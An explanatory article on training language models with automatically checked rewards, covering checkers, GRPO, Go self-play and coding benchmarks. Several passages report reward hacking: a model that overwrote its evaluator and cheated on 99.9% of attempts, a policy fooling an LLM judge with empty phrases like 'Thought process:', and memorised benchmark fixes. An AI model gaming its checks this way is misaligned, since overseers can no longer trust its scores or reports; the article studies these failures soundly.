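# Automatically checkable outcomes as training signals for AI: running code, checked proofs and market results

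## What makes an outcome automatically checkable

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one short piece (a token) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of writing. This gives the model wide knowledge, but the most likely continuation of a hard mathematics problem may well be a wrong answer. So developers add later stages of training, many of which use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary, in which an agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Here the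 policy is the language model itself. An attempt is one complete try at a task, such as an answer, a program or a proof.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare sample answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those ratings. The reward model can score far more attempts than people have time to read. But its score is only a prediction of what a person would have preferred, and the model being trained can learn to exploit errors in that prediction.

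The alternative is to have a program score the responses. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The recipe keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a function that checks whether the answer matches a known one or whether the response obeys a stated constraint. A correct response earns a fixed reward and anything else earns zero. Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar choice in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model had to put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a set place, such as a box, so that a rule could find and grade it. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy,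 a founding member of OpenAI, called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training in a year-end review excerpted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025).

A checkable outcome is a result of a model's work that an automatic procedure, or a recorded event in the world, can score without human judgment of the individual case. The procedure that does the scoring is called the checker or, in much of the literature, the verifier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual ones: algebra software for mathematics, unit tests (short programs that run the code on chosen inputs) for software, proof checking for formal logic, database lookup for factual questions, and the final result in games. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, adds tool use and the simulated workplaces of AI agents, but calls prose "extremely unverifiable."

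People still write the answer key or the tests, so their judgment goes into designing the check instead of grading each attempt. This creates a gap between the intended property, which is what the designer wants from the work, and the checked property, which is what the checker tests. A designer may want a function that sorts any list of numbers, while the checker tries it on ten lists. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes this gap using an intended reward, *r*\*, and the reward the checker gives, *r̃*. A false positive is a wrong attempt that passes, with *r̃* = 1 and *r*\* = 0, and a false negative is a right attempt that the checker rejects. The survey notes that *r*\* itself depends on what the designer cares about. A correct answer that rests on faulty steps is a success if the designer cares only about answers, and a false positive if the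 designer cares about reasoning.

### Three conditions for practice

In *Verifiability*, a post from November 2025, Karpathy argues that the best clue to which jobs computers would take over in the 1980s was whether someone could spell out the task as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. With neural networks, the developer states an objective and searches for a network that meets it, so the best clue is now whether a machine can score the work. According to Karpathy, how far an AI can "practice" a task depends on whether the environment is resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that the model can make a great many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score any attempt.

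The first two conditions matter because training works by comparing many attempts and favoring the better ones, and on a hard task most early attempts fail. Karpathy used the three conditions to explain why models had advanced much further in mathematics and code than in creative and strategic work.

### Go, the clean case

The board game Go meets these conditions about as well as anything can. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) announced a program that had learned the game without any human examples. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning partly from records of human play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how the new program started from random moves and played against itself. At the end of each game, a routine applied the rules and returned +1 for a win or −1 for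 a loss. The network then adjusted itself to predict the winner and the moves that a look-ahead search had preferred. Each new game needed only an empty board, and at about 0.4 seconds of computation per move, the program played 4.9 million games in roughly three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted expert moves more accurately than the self-taught network, but the self-taught player beat it after less than 24 hours of training. Training on a score that comes from the rules is not limited by the skill of the people who would otherwise supply the examples.

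Go has another advantage that is not on Karpathy's list. Winning is the whole aim, so the property being checked is the same as the property the designer wants.

The rules of Go almost determine the result on their own, but human players usually stop before they have settled every boundary on the board, and agree between themselves which stones are dead. Silver and colleagues found human scoring rules ill-defined for games that end early, so they trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a formal version suited to computers, and held the evaluation matches under Chinese rules. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, exploited the difference between formal and human scoring to beat KataGo, a very strong open-source program that learned by a similar method. They trained an opponent that secures one corner, leaves stray stones inside KataGo's much larger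 territory, and gets KataGo to pass. Once both sides pass, the game is over, and under Tromp-Taylor rules the stray stones cancel the territory around them. This opponent loses to human amateurs, but it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without look-ahead search. KataGo lost those games under the formal rules, although most human players would have said it was winning easily.

### Harder cases

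Comparing an answer with a key comes closest to Go, because the model can retry the problem at will, the comparison takes very little compute, and nobody has to read the attempt. But the software making the comparison has to recognize that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning and ran the results through four widely used checkers. The share accepted ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% across the checkers. For one library on its default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. It would accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a period. These figures are not error rates for an actual training run, because the rewrites are artificial and a real model will produce some of the forms far more often than others. The key also covers only the final answer,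 so a lucky guess scores as well as a sound derivation.

A server logs a user's thumbs-up automatically, but the rating is a person's opinion of one reply, so it doesn't meet the definition of a checkable outcome. Repeated attempts are also hard and expensive to score this way, because no user will rate a thousand versions of the same reply. Developers can instead train a reward model on the clicks, but that model predicts human preferences. A click also shows only that somebody liked the reply, not that the reply was right. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an update of April 25, 2025 that made ChatGPT too eager to please. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI thought that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, and that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal," a passage that Willison (2025)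 highlighted.

A language model acting as judge meets all three of Karpathy's conditions, but it can be fooled by responses that contain no answer. The judge reads the question, a reference answer and the attempt, and returns yes or no as often as the developer likes. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The model being trained had cut its responses to fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step," and the judge, an open model called Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking them correct. Zhao and colleagues then tried empty phrases on other judges. "Thought process:" with nothing after it passed 60% to 90% of the time with leading open models of the day, and punctuation alone fooled OpenAI's GPT-4o in up to 35% of cases. OpenAI's o1 was fooled less often, 6% of the time on average by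 Gupta and Joshi's tally.

Sources differ on whether a model acting as a judge counts as a checker. *Tulu 3* used a deterministic function, while Gupta and Joshi list judges as one of three kinds of verifier, alongside comparing answers and running the work. A judge seems closer to a reward model, since its verdict is a trained network's estimate and could change with the wording.

A share price a year from now has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The exchange records the price, nobody disputes it, and a few lines of code can compare it with a forecast. But no one can run the year again, and each attempt takes a year to score. Much of the price's movement is also unrelated to the quality of the forecast, so a single result is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good. Developers can ask about past years instead, provided that the model has not already been exposed to the results.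 A broader proposal by David Silver of the AlphaGo Zero team and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, faces the same difficulty. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they want agents to learn from measurable signals in the world, such as a user's resting heart rate or test results. These signals are factual, but many of them arrive slowly and only once.

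Developers can use Karpathy's three conditions to check whether a model can practice a task, but not whether the practice rewards the right thing. A judge can meet all three and still be wrong, and a share price is beyond dispute even though it fails two of them.

### The argument that a checked outcome is ground truth

Advocates of RLVR often make the stronger claim too, calling the reward ground truth, meaning the fact itself rather than someone's estimate of it. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) credits the method with eliminating the subjectivity of human preferences. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) goes further, claiming that ground-truth rewards effectively eliminate reward hacking: "The model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker." A few lines later, however, the same survey warns of solutions that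 pass verification but fail to generalize. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* acknowledges one type of failure, in which work passes without being correct.

There is something to the claim, since nobody can flatter a compiler. But it is the conclusion of an argument, and the argument needs four premises:

1. The checker gives the right verdict on the property it tests.
2. That property is the one the designer wants.
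3. The model can affect the verdict only by producing work that has the property.
4. What the model learns under the check carries over to work that nobody checks.

How many of these a person needs depends on the purpose. A mathematician who wants a proof of one particular theorem, and already has the checker's result, doesn't need the fourth. A company that trains a model on puzzles to prepare it for office work needs all of them.

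The first premise can fail because of a rounding rule. One checker in Xin's audit treats two numbers as equal when they differ by no more than one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the key has 10,000. In the audit, it rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more.

The second can fail even when the checker makes no mistakes. Lean is a proof assistant, software in which people write proofs as code, and a small core program called the kernel checks each step. The kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, as Gupta and Joshi note, but it cannot check whether that statement captures the problem the mathematician had in mind.

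A coding model that can write to the folder holding its own tests can pass by replacing them, even if the tests are accurate and well chosen. Gupta and Joshi include an experiment by Wu in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite its evaluator. The model ended up cheating on 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

KataGo provides an example for the fourth. Wang and colleagues trained another opponent, which needs no scoring trick and instead lures KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs can beat this opponent. KataGo had trained on millions of games with exact results, but its games against itself had not prepared it for this kind of position. Its developer later added such positions to the training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes a new version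 of the attack that won 56% of games against the retrained program, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move. The final score exposes this failure in Go, but a similar failure could go unnoticed on tasks without a check. On those tasks, Karpathy wrote, ability has to come from generalization, "fingers crossed," or from weaker means such as imitation.

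## How a pass or fail verdict trains a model

A checker judges a finished attempt, but a language model writes one token at a time, and training can only change how likely each token is. The usual method for turning the verdict into changes in these probabilities is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. *DeepSeekMath* still scored attempts with a reward model, but *DeepSeek-R1* used GRPO with rules to score reasoning tasks.

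### One training step

The model first writes a group of attempts at the same task, choosing tokens with some randomness so that the attempts differ. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 attempts per question and DeepSeek-R1 sampled 16, while *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) used 8. The checker gives each attempt a reward, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training program then works out each attempt's advantage, which is how far it did better or worse than its group:

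*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures the spread of the rewards, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. If 6 of the 8 had passed, each pass would get +0.58 and each failure −1.73, because the rarer result always gets an advantage further from zero. Giving each pass a reward of 10 instead of 1 would leave the advantages unchanged, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale.

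To update the model, the program computes, for every token in an attempt, the small change to the model's parameters that would make that token more likely. It multiplies each change by the attempt's advantage and averages over the attempts, so tokens from passing attempts become more likely and tokens from failing ones less likely. The updated model then writes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

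The original method penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. It also uses clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability, typically to 20% up or down. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, dropped the penalty because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. It also raised the upper clipping limit to 28%. At 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Under the old limit, the attempts in some groups had become nearly identical, which leaves little to compare.

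### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Such a group still takes as much computation to generate and check as any other.

In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) derived how strongly a mixed group of passing and failing attempts moves the model. Let μ be the share of attempts that pass and σ the group's standard deviation. Each passing attempt has an advantage of (1 − μ)/σ, so together the passing attempts push with a strength of μ(1 − μ)/σ. With rewards of 0 and 1, σ² equals μ(1 − μ), so this strength equals σ. The push away from the failing attempts is equally strong. With eight attempts, σ is 0.33 for one pass and 0.43 for two, and it peaks at 0.5 for four.

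A task that the model passes with probability *p* gives a unanimous group of *G* attempts with probability *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ. On hard tasks this happens most of the time unless the group is large:

| Chance of passing one attempt | All 8 agree | All 16 agree | All 64 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 25% | 10% | 1% | under 1% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | under 1% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
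| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that the model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. They found that 44% of the problems would give no signal with groups of 8, and 17% would give none with groups of 64. They count 11.2% as giving no signal at any group size, because the model passed either none or all of its 64 attempts. That seems too pessimistic for the hardest problems, since a problem with a true pass rate of 1% is more likely than not to go 64 attempts without a pass, as the last row of the table shows.

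So a developer wants tasks that the model passes some of the time, ideally about half. The right set keeps changing, because the model starts to pass every attempt at tasks it has mastered. DAPO therefore keeps sampling new tasks and discarding those where every attempt passes or every attempt fails, until it has a full batch to update on. This filter raised the score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 42 to 50. That was the largest gain from any of DAPO's changes, but the filter was added last, on top of four others, and might have helped less on its own.

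Filtering does not always help. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that the run with filtering did worse than the run without it, while using more compute. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a filter with a fixed group size mostly discards the hard tasks, those at the edge of the model's ability, and proposes making more attempts at them. Bay and Yearick calculate that a task the model passes half the time needs 11 attempts to give 95% of the update that a very large group of attempts would give, while a task it passes 5% of the time needs 69.

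Researchers also disagree about how much weight a rare pass should get. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that GRPO undervalues correct answers to hard questions. For a task with a true pass rate of 5%, a pass should have an advantage of √(0.95/0.05), about 4.4. In a group of eight, its advantage is at most 2.65, because the pass itself raises the group's mean to at least one in eight. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) therefore amplifies the advantage of such passes. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues instead that dividing by the standard deviation distorts how questions are weighted by difficulty, and its variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division. A group with one pass in eight then moves the model 44% as strongly as an evenly split group, instead of 66%.

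The two sides judge the division by different goals. Training without it aims at the plain average pass rate, while adding it puts extra weight on very hard and very easy tasks. Bay and Yearick compared training with and without the division in a simulation of 6,000 tasks. The hardest quarter reached an average pass rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But each simulated task had its own parameter, so nothing learned on one could help with another, and the result may not hold for a language model.

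### Partial credit

Another way to get a signal from a group of failures is to reward partial progress. A program might earn a reward equal to the share of tests it passes, or an answer might earn some reward for being in the right format. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training on one or a few graphics processors, recommends partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with a format reward that had the same weight as the reward for correctness. Once every attempt in a group follows the format, they all earn the same format reward, and subtracting the group's mean cancels it out.

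GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes partial credit risky because it can turn a small reward into a large advantage. If all eight programs in a group fail, but one passes a single easy test out of ten and earns 0.1 while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.033. The program that passed the test then gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a fully correct program would get if it were the only success in its group. The developer meant to give a tenth of the reward, but training pushes the model toward whatever passed the easy test as strongly as it would toward a correct solution. Under Dr. GRPO, the push would be a tenth as strong.

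Verma recounts a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In such cases, the book advises first checking each component of the reward, then making the extra credit depend on a correct answer. If that condition is strict, though, a group with no correct answers again gives no signal, which is the problem partial credit was meant to solve.

Penalties can also hurt training. DAPO's developers at first penalized every attempt that ran past the length limit, even when the reasoning was sound. Leaving those attempts out of the update raised the AIME score from 30 to 36. They later added a penalty that grows gradually as an attempt nears the limit. *Tulu 3* reports worse results from adding a reward model's score to the checker's verdict than from using the verdict alone. DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, which made the text more readable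 but slightly lowered performance.

### Keeping only the successes

A simpler method is to discard the failed attempts and train on the rest. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it a few worked examples, had it write out reasoning and an answer for each question, kept the attempts with correct answers, and trained the original model to imitate them. They repeated the cycle with the improved model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final model scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a model 30 times as large that was trained to give answers directly.

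Zelikman and colleagues showed that training only on successes approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0, without subtracting the mean reward. Failures get a reward of 0, so they drop out of the update. In the example with two passes out of eight, the model would learn to imitate the two passes and learn nothing from the six failures, whereas GRPO would also make those failures less likely. Training only on successes also keeps training the model on tasks it already passes every time.

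Neither method learns anything from a task that the model always fails, and STaR stopped improving once it solved no new problems. To get past this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer to a question it had failed and asked for reasoning that leads to it. If the reasoning reached that answer, they removed the hint and trained the model on the question and reasoning as if it had worked without help. This gives a training signal on tasks where GRPO has none. But because the model had already seen the answer, reaching it is weaker evidence that the reasoning was sound.

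### Warm-up and the DeepSeek models

The more common remedy for a model that never passes is supervised training on worked examples before reinforcement learning starts. *Tulu 3*, the paper that introduced the term RLVR, started with models that had already been through supervised training and training on human preferences. Its reinforcement learning stage used about 30,000 prompts and an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). Scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose modestly from 84.3% to 87.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and stayed at 93.5% for the 70-billion-parameter one.

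DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek described in January 2025, improved much more, without a warm-up. DeepSeek took a base model with 671 billion parameters, asked it to write its reasoning and then its answer, and rewarded only correctness and format. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 updates, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the average of the human competitors. DeepSeek skipped the warm-up because it thought human solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that a model needs to learn.

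However, the base model could already solve some competition problems, as its starting score shows. According to DeepSeek, its pre-training data included a lot of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not add those answers on purpose, but they may have partly served as a warm-up.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1 in stages. Supervised training on a few thousand conversational examples produced a model that scored 59.0% on AIME, and reinforcement learning raised this to 74.0%. DeepSeek then collected good attempts, much as in STaR, and used them with other data for a second round of supervised training. A last stage of reinforcement learning combined checked rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

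The extra stages improved the model's instruction following far more than its mathematics. The finished model scored 83.3% on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, against 46.6% for R1-Zero. On AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 79.8%, only about two points above R1-Zero.

### Spreading one verdict over a long attempt

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it and passes, the mistake gets the same +1.73 as the correction. The method relies on useful steps turning up more often in passes than in failures over many attempts. Working out which steps deserve the reward is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as attempts get longer. R1-Zero's attempts could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to 65,536.

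To address the problem, PPO uses a second network, the value model, which predicts the final reward from each point in the attempt. If the prediction jumps after a step, that step gets more credit. But the value model is usually about as large as the model being trained, and accurate predictions for every token are hard to learn when the only reward comes at the end. Dropping the value model roughly halves the memory and computation needed for training, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026).

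The original GRPO formula also divides each attempt's contribution by its length. A failed attempt of 10,000 tokens is therefore penalized a tenth as much per token as a failed attempt of 1,000, which biases the model toward longer wrong answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this bias may account for some of the growth in R1-Zero's responses, which DeepSeek presented as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. DAPO instead gives every token in the batch equal weight, which added only one point on AIME but made training more stable.

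Assigning credit from a single verdict is harder for agents, which may search, edit files and run programs many times before the checker runs once. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, attributes stalled or collapsed training runs on long tasks to sparse and hard-to-check rewards. It lists several remedies, including APPO, which scores the points where an attempt could have branched to narrow down where the credit belongs. Another method, GiGPO, extracts denser signals from the same final outcomes. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents trained with GiGPO, PPO or plain GRPO all beat their base models, even when the base models had many tries. This result bears on the dispute over whether such training adds new ability. Developers can also reward individual steps, but that requires a way to judge them.

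### How much information a verdict carries

A pass or fail verdict carries one bit of information if both results are equally likely, and less otherwise. The average is 0.81 bits at a pass rate of 25% and 0.08 bits at 1%, because an expected failure reveals almost nothing. This is another reason to choose tasks of medium difficulty. The verdict carries even less information if the checker sometimes makes mistakes. It also doesn't reward a model for stating its confidence accurately, which matters in forecasting.

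R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training, 512 for each of its 10,400 updates. The correctness verdict on each attempt carried at most one bit, so all the verdicts together carried less than 700 kilobytes. The base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, nearly 3 million for every verdict, and each token had provided a training signal. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates the capacity of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, at roughly 3 bits for each token of its training data. By that rough measure, a few words of ordinary text could teach a model more than the verdict on an attempt tens of thousands of tokens long.

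The essay *bits per sample* defines learning per unit of computation as the number of samples the computation allows, multiplied by the bits in each sample. For most of training, reinforcement learning does badly on both. The limit of one bit per sample comes from giving a single verdict at the end, as *sft v rl* (2025) points out, and rewards along the way would raise it.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why the method works when each verdict carries so little information. Part of the answer is probably that the model has already written the solution, using what it learned in pre-training, and the verdict only has to mark it as worth repeating. That would explain why R1-Zero could improve so much from so few bits, and why a model that never produces a correct attempt doesn't improve.

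### A recipe from 2026

*LegoEnv* (2026) applies the same method to agents. It builds environments, each a task packaged with tools and a checker, by recombining parts of other environments. Before training, it confirms that replaying a known solution earns the reward and that doing nothing does not. It then uses GRPO to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on 1,516 environments. A teacher model had solved most of these in one to six of eight attempts, and had never solved the other 220, which were kept for exploration. The selection therefore mostly favors tasks that gave the teacher mixed results. If the model in training is weaker than the teacher, many of its groups could still be all failures.

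The pass rate rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3% within 40 steps, then fluctuated within that range. Every saved version of the model scored above the starting point, but none of the differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. The reward on the training environments kept rising after the pass rate leveled off. *LegoEnv* attributes this to the model fitting those particular environments after it had learned whatever carried over to others.

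## Running code against tests

Programs suit this kind of training because a computer can run them. The checker feeds the program some inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. Two very different programs can earn the same reward because the checker compares only their outputs, not their code.

### From a program to a reward

The smallest tasks are exercises of a few lines. HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 Python exercises, gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. A test runner calls the function inside a container, an isolated software environment that is deleted afterward. The isolation is needed because a half-trained model may write code that deletes files or never stops. In the simplest scheme, a program that passes every test within the time limit receives a reward of 1, and any other program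 receives 0.

CodeRL, a method that Salesforce researchers published in 2022, was an early example of training on test results. It gave the lowest reward to a program that did not compile, a slightly higher one to a program that crashed, and a higher one still to a program that ran but produced a wrong output. Only a program that passed every test got a positive reward.

Most professional programming changes existing software, and SWE-bench, released in 2023, builds its tasks from such changes. Each task starts from an issue, a report of a bug or missing feature that the developers of an open-source Python project have since resolved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the files. The checker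 applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they catch a patch that breaks something else. The attempt succeeds only if every test in both groups passes.

Training takes many more tasks than people could write by hand. R2E-Gym, a public collection of training environments, takes its tasks from past changes to open-source projects. SWE-smith plants bugs in working code, so the correct fix is to undo the planted bug. SWE-smith also released 5,016 agent attempts that had passed their tests and used them to train a model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, by imitation, much as STaR did with correct answers.

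In some tasks, the model has to make code faster. The checker has to run the tests first, because a program can be fast by skipping the work, and then time the programs that pass. The reward might be the old running time divided by the new one. But the same program takes a slightly different time on each run. When every attempt in a group is equally fast, GRPO still divides these timing errors by their standard deviation, which produces advantages as large as those from real differences in speed. Developers can time each program repeatedly on an idle machine and ignore gains below a threshold. Even then, the measured speed holds only for that hardware and those inputs.

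### What a pass shows

A pass shows that the program behaved correctly on the tested inputs. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval. The exercise is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program found the common elements and sorted them, but then converted the result to a Python set, which removes duplicates and does not preserve order.

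| First list | Second list | Correct output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | (empty) | (empty) | (empty) |
| 5, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 4, 3, 2, 8 | 3, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6, 8, 1 | 6, 8, 1 | 1, 6, 8 | 8, 1, 6 |

The first three rows are HumanEval's own tests. The program passes them by luck, although they look sensible and include an empty list and lists of different lengths. The standard version of Python puts the members of a small set into eight slots, and picks the slot for a whole number by its remainder after division by 8. The numbers 0 to 7 therefore come out in order, while 8 goes into the first slot. All three tests have an 8 only in the first list, so it never appears in the output.

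If a wrong program fails on a share *f* of possible inputs, then *n* tests on random inputs all miss the fault with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. When *f* is 1%, ten tests miss it 90% of the time, and 764 tests almost never miss it. When the fault appears on one input in a million, 764 tests still miss it 99.9% of the time. Trying every input is rarely possible. A function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take nearly 600 years to try at a billion tests a second, so only a proof about the program can cover them all.

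HumanEval has about ten tests per exercise, and Liu and colleagues raised the average to 764. They showed ChatGPT each reference solution, asked it for difficult inputs, and then altered those inputs automatically, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. The reference solution supplied the expected outputs. Nearly all of the 26 models scored lower on the larger set. The biggest relative drop was 19.3% when a model had one try at each exercise and 28.9% when it had 100. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Two open models scored higher than ChatGPT on the larger set but not on the original one.

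The choice of tests mattered more than the number. Liu and colleagues chose about 16 tests per exercise that caught nearly as many wrong programs as the full set, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on them. When they chose tests only to cover the same branches of the reference solution (the alternative paths created by its "if" statements), GPT-4 scored 86.0%, because a test can run a faulty line of code without exposing the fault. The most useful tests were ones that had already caught wrong programs from other models.

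All of this relies on the reference solutions, and 18 of HumanEval's 164 were defective. One, meant to check dates, rejected December 31, and none of the original tests caught the mistake. Liu and colleagues rewrote the solutions before using them. Extra tests can also be too strict. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP, another set of short exercises, in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of the samples that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these supposed false positives were wrong.

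### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench takes its hidden tests from the developers' own change to the project, so the tests may require details specific to that change. In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove tasks with this problem. It had three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI reported a second audit, covering 138 of the 500 tasks, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

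In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test file imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name crashes the tests. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the task description didn't ask for. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

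OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 struggled with them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other tasks are sound, the about 82 flawed ones make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, had confidently put the error rate at 5% to 10%, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

These flaws understate models' ability, but training on the answers can inflate their scores. OpenAI found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included roughly which version of the project had added it. The patch may be good, but passing the tests is weak evidence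 of how the model would do on a project absent from its training data.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks in several languages. It withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. An AI-assisted review flagged 200 of the 731 tasks, and engineers flagged 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, which the AI-assisted review found in 4.1% of tasks and the engineers found in 9.4%.

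In October, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) released *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. Their 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review, changing 391 tasks and discarding 89. If a test required something that the instruction left out, they added it to the instruction and kept the test as it was. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task, then had to solve it from the new instruction. In one task, the program had to list installed applications, and the hidden test expected "Sample" where the instruction led models to report "Sample.app". No model had solved the task. After the engineers added a phrase about removing the ending, all five systems they tried solved it.

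Many other repairs were to the grading software. One test runner could start 128 parallel workers on a small test file, crash, and report that it had run no tests. Even the first premise of the ground-truth argument is false for a checker like this, because its verdict is wrong about the property it tests.

On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, and every task was solvable by at least one model. Broken tasks therefore probably account for much of the gap between the two older benchmarks, which *Vibe Coding* (2026) treats as a measure of inflation. It reports that Claude Fable 5 drops from 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified to 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro. The comparison with the repaired benchmark is imperfect because Fable 5.1 is a later model and the repair also removed tasks.

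### Tests that accept wrong code

Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks because the tests checked too little. One task asked for a new cache, a store of recent results, but a version that never stored or returned anything passed the tests. Readers cannot detect this kind of flaw from a high score, because the wrong patches count as successes.

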